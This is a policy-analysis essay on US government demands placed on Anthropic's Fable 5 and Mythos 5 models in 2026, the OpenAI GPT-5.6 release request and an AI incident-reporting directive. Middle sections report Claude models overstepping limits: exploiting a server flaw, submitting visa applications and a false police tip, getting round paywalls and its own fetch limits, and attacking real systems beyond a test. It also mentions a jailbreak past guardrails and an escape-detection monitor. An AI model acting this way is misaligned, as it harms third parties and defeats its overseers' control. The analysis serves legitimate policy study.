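In the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He did not ask the company to change either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the text, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Readers have to infer which of the four kinds of demand he was making, using the law he cited, what officials said at the time and the terms they later accepted.

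### What the letter required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a given item. The bureau can send the letter privately, and it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A toolmaker that gets one knows it can comply by stopping shipments to that customer. The bureau doesn't have to describe a fault in that case because there is nothing wrong with the tool, whereas Anthropic received its letter during an argument about a fault.

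HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction that the letter covered: sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so the last clause applied to some of Anthropic's own engineers. The requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter. Published accounts mention no change to the models that would end it.

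Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", broadly the intelligence arm of a foreign military, in certain countries. Reuters also saw the letter, and its report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, names China and Russia. Lutnick stated the risk in the words the regulation requires but did not explain why he believed it existed.

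The legal ground is also much narrower than the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of § 744.22 odd because that section concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered every foreign person. The law treats a release to a French engineer in San Francisco as an export to France, which is not one of those countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is more sympathetic to the concern about risk, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence worldwide.

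The regulation uses the term "diversion", which in export control means that an item ends up with someone other than its approved recipient. For a hosted model, this could mean that a spy steals the weights, an approved customer shares an account, an intelligence officer subscribes under a false name, or a foreign company distils the model from its answers. Each case needs a different remedy, so the term does little to clarify what Lutnick wanted.

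### Whether using a model is an export

Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights, and lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic exports anything when it serves a foreign user. Each legal position implies a different kind of demand.

The case against treating access as an export is strong. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, companies have also relied on three bureau opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would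 extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein points out that the House did so because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can train a copy from the model's answers (distillation). This is not true of most cloud software. Harvard Law Review answers that laborious extraction is possible with object code too. That answer is weaker now than it was in June, because three US agencies warned in September that six China-based companies had distilled American models on a large scale. Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as an attack tool. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify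 any such items.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Rozenshtein, writing before Lutnick's letter was public, identified three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. A control on the weights would affect the foreign staff who handle the files but not customers, so Anthropic would respond with weight security and insider-risk controls. If dangerous answers are the problem, Anthropic can block them with a misuse safeguard. If the control covers any use, there is no flaw for engineers to fix, and the company can only check nationality or shut the model down. The letter controlled any use by a foreigner, but officials mostly talked as if dangerous answers were the problem.

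### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks disputed that the bypass was minor, saying it let people operate a cyberweapon. His account is partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

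A demand for a patch is much easier to meet than the reported demand that nobody be able to jailbreak Anthropic's models at all. An engineer could finish a patch in weeks but could never show that no jailbreak remained.

Anthropic took the models down the same day and called the order a misunderstanding. It said in its statement that it had received only verbal evidence. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted officials to use that power through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

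A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval. If that is right, officials had a good idea of the model's abilities by 9 June, and the main thing they learned in the next three days was that someone had got past its safeguards. This supports Sacks's account of what the order was about, although it comes from Anthropic's side.

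The suspicion of Chinese access is harder to use as evidence, because reports differ on what the China-linked group did. Albergotti reports that it accessed Mythos, while Fortune (2026), summarising the same outlet's reporting, says it used the Fable jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Access to Mythos would suggest poor vetting or a stolen account, while use of the jailbreak would suggest weak classifiers. Anthropic says that it blocks use of its products from inside China and that the White House did not raise the matter in their talks. Officials may have acted on intelligence they did not want to share, but the company could not be expected to fix a problem that nobody had described to it.

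Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, because the procedure doesn't require it.

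Kessler's testimony carries more authority than Sacks's post, and the two are hard to reconcile. Kessler spoke of a risk of dissemination, which concerns who ends up with the model, while Sacks complained about guardrails. Anthropic also reports that CAISI has a high opinion of both the old and the new safeguards. If CAISI's researchers already held that opinion on 12 June, weak safeguards cannot have been their reason for concern. But they may have formed it only during the talks, and the assessment Kessler referred to is not public.

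### The terms of 26 and 30 June

According to people familiar with the matter, cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. A company can act on that condition only if it knows what the concerns are.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for named organisations. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, including federal agencies. Axios reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only for the listed organisations, while the public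 had to wait for the model with more safeguards.

The letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three promises that Lutnick recorded in it. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help officials draw up standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The first could refer to any of the four kinds of demand. The promise to work on standards concerns how future releases happen, and reporting malicious activity is mainly a matter of monitoring users. Set against the concerns of 12 June, the known terms look like this:

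| Concern in June | What the known terms did about it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique, although this is not among the three promises |
| Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk, and Anthropic promised to report malicious activity |
| Use by foreign nationals in general | Lutnick dropped the restriction |
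| Anthropic's foreign staff | Lutnick exempted them on 26 June, with no published condition |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Nothing that either side has made public |

Anthropic's post of 30 June described its side of the settlement in more detail. The company would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Apart from the classifier, these measures mostly concern future models or future jailbreaks.

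Lutnick's public explanations did not make things clearer. In a post on X, quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Bove reports that Lutnick also wrote about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to act as its makers intend, and nobody had accused Fable of failing to do that.

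Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no procedure for a hearing or an appeal. The government also continued to influence access after the legal control ended. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

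### The reading that fits best

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Sacks called the model's abilities those of a cyberweapon, and the order covered both products built on the same weights | Nobody is known to have asked for a less able model, and Anthropic announced no change to the underlying one |
| Misuse safeguard | The order followed a jailbreak, Sacks wanted a patch, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier | The order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak, and it did not restrict American users, who could also use one |
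| Weight security | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion, and the letter covered taking the model abroad | There was no report of stolen weights, and the known terms include no better protection for the files |
| Insider-risk control | The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff | It did not cover American staff, and the foreign staff got their access back before the public did |

The government is unlikely to have wanted a less capable model, since it let the same model go back on sale worldwide the morning after the controls ended. The way officials talked does lend some support to the capability reading. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

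A demand for a better misuse safeguard fits the order best. It explains the order's timing, what Sacks asked for, what Anthropic built and why Fable 5 returned last. Mythos 5 could go back to approved organisations without any repair, but Fable 5 was for the general public and needed its safeguards.

The order's focus on foreigners is weaker evidence against this reading than it seems. Export law gave Commerce a quick way to restrict foreign persons and no obvious way to restrict Americans, so an order with any of the four aims would have looked much the same. Kessler sounded like an official who had used the power available to him when he told the hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

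It is harder to explain why the order included Mythos 5. Officials feared that a jailbreak would turn Fable into Mythos, but the organisations in Project Glasswing already had Mythos with Anthropic's permission, and Lutnick could have named Fable 5 alone. If officials were also worried about who was in the programme, that would explain the inclusion. It would also fit the reported alarm about a South Korean telecommunications firm with suspected ties to China, the list of approved users on 26 June, and the continued coordination after the controls had ended. The order was probably meant both to get Fable's safeguards repaired and to give officials a say over who could use Mythos. If Anthropic's account of the talks is accurate, officials explained only the first aim on 12 June.

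Some observers suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute. The settlement after 18 days makes punishment unlikely as the main purpose, but the dispute may still have made officials less patient.

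### The request about GPT-5.6

During its talks with Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request grew out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy.

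OpenAI's instruction was much easier to follow than Anthropic's. No one alleged a flaw, so there was no fix to agree on. The company had to hold back the general release and tell the government who was getting the model. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but he was objecting to the procedure and evidently understood what officials wanted him to do.

The request was less clear about its purpose. Limiting access can serve several of the aims on the list. Restricting the model to a few customers keeps out people who would misuse it and leaves anyone trying to distill it with fewer accounts to work from. It can also allow time to test safeguards or for defenders to repair their software. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks", so it expected the restriction to end without any particular change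 to the model.

This also helps explain the confusion in June. The letter to Anthropic restricted access too, but officials described it as a way to get something fixed. A company under an access restriction needs to know whether it is supposed to wait, vet its customers or fix something.

### What Claude did on real websites

The October directive began with unintended actions by Claude, not with foreign users or jailbreaks. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour it had found in tests of Claude and in its staff's use of it. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services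 to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and did not name the organisations, but officials gave more details. A State Department official told Axios that one of Anthropic's testing models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

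Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than several earlier ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for more cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no others as serious.

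Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

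### Model conduct as a fifth kind

A demand about model conduct asks the developer to change what a model does on its own initiative. One way to recognise such a case is to ask whether the model would still have taken the harmful action if every user were honest, every employee were loyal and nobody had stolen anything.

The hacking tests are a borderline case because the testers did ask the model to attack something. They are a matter of conduct because the model also attacked systems outside the exercise, which nobody had asked it to do. If a criminal had told the model to attack those systems, it would have been misuse.

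None of the other four kinds would have dealt with the visa applications. A capability limit could have stopped them only by removing the model's ability to fill in web forms, which many customers need. A limit on hacking ability would have done more in the hacking tests, because the model couldn't have broken into a stranger's server. It would have reduced the damage the model could do, but it wouldn't have made the model more likely to stay within its instructions.

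Misuse safeguards are designed to stop users who want harmful help, but Anthropic's testers were not trying to obtain visas. In the hacking tests, the classifiers were also off, because testers need to see what the model can do without them. Weight security was irrelevant because the weights stayed in place.

A model working as an agent has authorised access to tools and sometimes goes beyond what its operators allowed, much like an employee who abuses a password. Insider-risk controls come closest to addressing this. Limiting access by task, keeping logs and requiring a person to approve risky actions would all help. But a company could apply those controls to all its staff and still leave the model free to submit forms. Background checks also have no obvious equivalent for a model.

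The same type of tool can also meet different kinds of demand. Anthropic now runs a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This classifier monitors the model's actions, while the one that blocks requests for attack code monitors users' requests. An official who asked only for "better classifiers" might get either one.

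A developer can meet a demand about conduct by training the model to behave differently or by confining it so that bad behaviour does less harm. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a form of confinement. That should prevent another batch of visa applications from a test, but it does not change the model, and disconnecting Claude can't protect customers who use it to work on the web.

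Whether the model itself needs to change depends partly on why it acted as it did. If Claude attacked real systems only because it believed it was in a simulation, honest instructions and a properly closed test environment might be enough. Anthropic tested this by editing one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is good evidence that confinement alone would not fully fix the problem. But Anthropic also found that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they did, and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The visa forms and the police tip suggest that milder overreach can occur in ordinary work.

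### What the October directive left open

The directive came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force issued it as a statement to Axios, which Curi and colleagues reproduce in full. Under the directive, AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and "implement concrete safeguards to ensure these failures do not reoccur". The task force called the process "not optional". It also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and affected organisations, and to provide remediation to anyone harmed.

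In some ways this was a better demand than the June letter. It was public, it applied to every company, and it followed from events that both sides described in broadly similar terms. Much of it concerned what a company should do after an incident, and a company can do those things without knowing what the government thinks went wrong.

The task force did not define "incident", however. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as covering "rogue behavior", which would limit it to model conduct, but the words "incidents involving their models" could equally cover a jailbreak or a theft of weights. Emil Michael, the defence official building the reporting system, is to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The visa applications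 that prompted the exercise fit none of the three named categories, so they would have to count as "other issues".

A wide definition may be sensible for reporting, since officials would rather hear about a theft than argue over its category. It works less well for the duty to prevent a recurrence, because a company would respond to a stolen file and a false police tip with entirely different work. A reporting duty also doesn't cover a model that is too capable until somebody misuses it or it does something harmful itself, because before then there is no incident to report.

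The task force also did not set a threshold for reporting. Anthropic's four categories cover acts as different as using a link shortener to get round a limit in Claude's own tool and sending a false tip about a killing. A company that reported everything its first scan flagged would overwhelm the government with transcripts, and one that reported only serious break-ins would have left out the visa forms.

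The word "immediately" is also ambiguous, because it could mean immediately after an incident or immediately after its discovery. Claude submitted the first visa application in May. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. That was about five months after the first application but at most two weeks after the discovery, and Anthropic presumably needed some of those two weeks to establish what had happened. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it didn't specify which starting point it meant.

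The demand for safeguards that "ensure" no recurrence has the same weakness as the demand that no jailbreak be possible. A developer can make a kind of overreach rarer and catch it sooner, but can't promise that a model will never do it again while it still has access to the web. A strict reading of the requirement therefore favours disconnecting models over improving their behaviour. If the requirement means that developers must take reasonable precautions, officials would still have to decide what those are.

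The directive's legal force is also doubtful. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the accord that the White House had announced on 29 September. At that announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Curi and colleagues found nothing in the statement about how the government would enforce the new requirements or what penalties a company might face. In June, by contrast, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties but did not tell it what to fix.

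The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and, according to a White House account, did not discuss any new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until the middle of February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", the closest the task force has come to treating model conduct as a separate subject.

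## How an unclear demand complicates compliance

A company that receives an order it can't interpret still has to act on it, usually by a deadline. The argument that unclear demands lead to bad compliance runs like this:

1. The different kinds of demand call for different work.
2. Work on one kind does not deliver another, and can set it back.
3. A company under an unclear demand does not know which kind the government wants.
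4. Heavy penalties and a short deadline push the company towards the widest reading of the demand, or towards the fix that officials will notice most easily.
5. Therefore, an unclear demand tends to produce too much compliance, or compliance with the wrong thing.

The fixes require different amounts of work, since a new classifier takes weeks and the top level of weight security takes years. One fix also does not achieve what another does, because a classifier does nothing about stolen weights. The argument needs more support for its claims that fixes can interfere with each other and that companies respond to pressure in the way it describes.

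### Fixes that work against each other

Barring Anthropic's foreign staff from both models made some sense as an insider-risk control, but it was counterproductive for getting a jailbreak fixed, because some of those people presumably worked on the safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people on that work by moving staff from other teams, so it can't have had many to spare.

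The partial clearance of 26 June did not fully solve this because, as Mayer Brown notes, it did not address Fable 5, the product that needed the repair. Until 30 June, then, a foreign engineer could work on the new classifier but apparently still needed a licence to test it on Fable. The order's wording also covered the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch. Even if Anthropic had managed to block only foreigners, it would have shut out some of the people best able to judge whether the repair worked.

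Another conflict is that customer data kept to detect misuse is also worth stealing. Anthropic stored Fable 5's traffic for 30 days for this purpose. That data would include customers' source code, sometimes with Fable's description of its flaws, which would help an attacker choose targets. It would also contain far more than the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic considers enough for a distillation attack, so a thief could copy some of the model's abilities without opening fake accounts. Reviewing the traffic also gives another group of staff sensitive access. Privacy Pointers, in *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, called the privacy issues around the model serious even before the June order.

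A developer can manage this conflict by encrypting the logs or by leaving them on systems that customers control, as Anthropic later arranged for large customers. But a company could reasonably delete the logs if told only to improve "security", or keep them longer if told only to stop misuse.

### Penalties and the widest reading

Uncertainty about a legal standard can push a company either way. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when it leads to too much caution and when to too little. In their model a company chooses how much risk to run, x. The expected harm to other people is L(x), and the company pays for it only if a court finds against it, which happens with probability F(x). Suppose the company is already at the level of risk that is best for society as a whole. It still gains by cutting risk further if

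F′(x) · L(x) > [1 − F(x)] · L′(x)

The left side is what the company saves because a finding against it becomes less likely. The right side is the profit it gives up, minus what it saves through smaller damages.

Suppose the harm is 100, one more unit of risk adds 10 to it, and the chance of an adverse finding is 40%. If each unit of risk also adds 10 percentage points to that chance, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so the company becomes more cautious than it should be. If each unit adds only 3 points, the left side falls to 3 while the right side stays at 6, and the company takes too much risk. A very vague standard can lead to too much risk-taking in this way, because extra care barely changes the chance of an adverse finding.

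This is a real objection, because the argument predicts only excessive compliance. But in cases like the one in June, the size of the penalty largely answers it. Calfee and Craswell show that the incentive to be overly cautious grows with the penalty for a slight violation. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the terms covered access by even one foreign user. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that regulators with limited resources may concentrate on the more egregious violations. One company among many may therefore get away with a small violation, but Anthropic couldn't hope to go unnoticed because Lutnick had written to it alone.

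Another assumption of the model is that the company knows what counts as being more careful and is unsure only how careful to be. A company that doesn't know which kind of demand it faces has a worse problem, because extra work to meet the wrong kind doesn't reduce its risk of a penalty. It will look for a step that seems to count under every reading, which for a hosted AI model means switching it off.

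Even a shutdown doesn't satisfy every reading of an unclear demand. The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on the machines where Anthropic kept them, and a hacker or an employee could have tried to steal them as easily on 13 June as on 11 June. If the government was worried about theft, the shutdown took both models away from customers without reducing that risk.

When a company has time to build a fix, the most visible one becomes attractive. Anthropic thought Amazon's jailbreak was minor, but it trained a classifier against it anyway and could then report a high success rate. It may have done so simply because officials had asked for a patch. But Dawn, carrying a Reuters story, reported during the talks that the government wanted assurances that the models "cannot be used to harm the US", which no engineer can give. A company facing such a demand can do little except make a visible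 improvement and hope officials accept it.

### Whether the June shutdown could have been narrower

Anthropic chose a general shutdown that the directive did not order, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

Anthropic probably had no alternative for Fable 5 that evening, as it had only hours to work out which users the order covered. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that users aren't asked their nationality when they sign up and can disguise their location with a cheap commercial service. Knowing their location wouldn't have been enough anyway, since the order covered foreigners inside the United States. Many users also reach the model through another company's product. i-SCOOP's *Fable 5 blocked outside the US after government export order* points out that Anthropic can't see who those users are, and the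 law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that software agents may pass requests to a model automatically.

The R Street Institute goes further and calls compliance "completely impossible". That is too strong for Mythos 5. Only about 200 organisations had access, and Anthropic knew who they were. It could have asked each one to certify that only citizens and permanent residents would use the model, much as defence contractors do with controlled technology. This would have taken days rather than hours, and Anthropic would still have faced penalties if a customer's certification was wrong. But some American defenders might have regained access well before 26 June.

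The government had more freedom than Anthropic to act narrowly. The 26 June clearance showed that Lutnick's department could write a more limited restriction when it wanted to.

The shutdown is therefore better evidence about deadlines and penalties than about unclear aims, since Anthropic understood whom it had to keep out. But the lack of a stated aim made a smaller offer hard to design. If officials were worried only about the jailbreak, Anthropic could have proposed sending all code-review requests to its weaker model for a few weeks, as it had done at launch with almost all biology questions. That offer would have been useless if they were worried about the list of Mythos users.

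Law firms also applied broad readings to companies that had received no letter. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to re-examine their controls for frontier models from any developer. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* warned that, taken to its extreme, the logic could lead global law firms to sort their lawyers by citizenship to decide who may use which tool.

Too much compliance harms security as well as business, though someone who thinks these models are extremely dangerous may not mind it. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls lead foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. His past examples include night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

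### Four readings and one deadline

Suppose a government orders a company to "make the model safe" within four weeks. The company can't get the order clarified, so it estimates how likely each of four interpretations is and how long each fix would take. The figures are invented.

| Reading | Odds | Fix | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguard | 50% | A new classifier | 2 weeks |
| Insider-risk control | 20% | New access rules and two-person approval | 3 weeks |
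| Weight security | 20% | A cap on outgoing data across all routes | 4 weeks |
| Capability limit | 10% | A retrained model | 20 weeks |

If the company fixes only the most likely problem, it has a 50% chance of failing to comply. One team would need 29 weeks to fix all four problems, and it couldn't finish even two by the deadline, because the quickest pair takes five weeks.

If the official said in one sentence which reading was right, the company could comply on time in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, it would learn on the first day that it needs either more time or a decision to withdraw the model.

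A large developer has separate teams for much of this work and could make the fixes at the same time. It would then cover the three quicker readings in four weeks, which also gives it a 90% chance of complying. This weakens the example, but the company would still pay for three fixes when the official wanted one. The fixes could also interfere with each other, for instance if new access rules locked out engineers who were still building the classifier. The retrained model would not be finished in time however many people the company hired.

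### The case for a vague demand

Officials can have good reasons for not explaining a demand, most obviously secrecy. If they know from an intercepted message that a foreign service is using a model, explaining the problem could alert that service and lead it to change how it communicates. Confidential letters to companies do leak. Harvard Law Review records that Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, four days after he sent it.

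Speed matters too, because nobody can take back stolen weights or a few good answers about a biological weapon. An official who gets a credible warning should not delay a demand for days to perfect its wording.

A precise demand is also easier to game. If the government tells a company to block one technique, the company may do only that, and an official who names a fix partly commits to accepting it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that specific rules become outdated quickly and can lead to box-ticking. Reinsch thinks technology companies are wrong to believe they can always fix a problem, because no fix is permanent or foolproof.

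Vague standards are normal in law, which requires drivers and doctors to take reasonable care without listing every precaution. A developer understands its own model much better than an official does, so it makes sense for the government to set the goal and let the developer choose how to meet it.

### Leaving the method open, or the aim

Much of this case supports leaving the method open, but it gives far less support to leaving the aim open, which was the problem in June. A driver required to take reasonable care knows that the aim is to avoid hurting people. The June order was like telling a driver that something about the car is unacceptable without saying whether it is the brakes or the door lock.

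Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court decides, for example, whether someone's driving was reasonable. Rules typically take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply, since each person has to predict what a court will decide. This favours standards where officials would otherwise have to study a great many situations in advance. The June order concerned one company and two models, and officials already had concerns in mind that they could have written down in a few sentences. Kaplow also treats the amount of detail as a separate question from timing, so even a very short demand can set out beforehand what the company has to achieve.

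Schuett and colleagues are more favourable to vagueness, at least for now. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, because safety practices are immature and regulators have limited expertise. But their conditions are demanding. Regulators and outside parties must closely monitor developers' compliance, governments must urgently build expertise, and the principles should probably give way to more rules over time. The recommendation also assumes that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. A large company can probably do that during a year of consultation, but it is much harder when the company has only an afternoon to comply and faces criminal penalties.

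Schuett and colleagues also discuss nine safety practices individually, listing securing model weights separately from preventing misuse. So a regulator who followed their advice and wrote only principles would still say which kind of safety each principle was about.

Stating the aim of a demand reveals less than officials might fear. For example, telling a developer "We are worried about who is on your list of Mythos users" reveals no source. The one exception is when officials suspect an insider, because a demand to tighten staff controls could warn that person. Officials would then have to tell a single trusted executive instead.

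Urgency can excuse officials for not explaining a demand on the first evening, but hardly by the second week. Mayer Brown observes that an emergency directive does not rule out more tailored controls later. Yet on 18 June, four House members were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to put things right (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Officials may have struggled to answer because different agencies had different concerns, but if so, they could have sent Anthropic a list of those concerns.

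A company can also game a vague demand by picking the reading that is cheapest to meet and claiming good faith, and the official will find it hard to show that the choice was wrong. The R Street Institute gives a related warning that regimes which look arbitrary invite gaming and selective compliance. The best protection against box-ticking is to state the aim and judge the result, for example by requiring that a new classifier also resist variations on the reported jailbreak.

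### LabMD and fair notice

Courts have faced a similar problem with data security. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had a file-sharing program called LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Outside assessors were to check the programme every two years for twenty years.

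A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Circuit Judge Tjoflat (2018) held for the court that the order was unenforceable because it demanded "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". He imagined the FTC trying to enforce it by complaining that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert would disagree. The judge couldn't tell from the order who was right. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company. An order to "make the model safe" could lead to the same disputes, with a classifier as x, a cap on outgoing data as y and staff vetting as z.

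Tjoflat also described an order that might have worked. The FTC had started from one concrete failure and could have told LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. Instead it used that failure to complain about the company's security as a whole. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders contained similar language, and that future orders might have to address specific deficiencies.

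The decision draws on the principle of fair notice, which bars the government from punishing people for disobeying a command they could not have understood. Tjoflat quotes the Supreme Court's view that clear orders are more necessary when penalties are severe. LabMD could have faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued.

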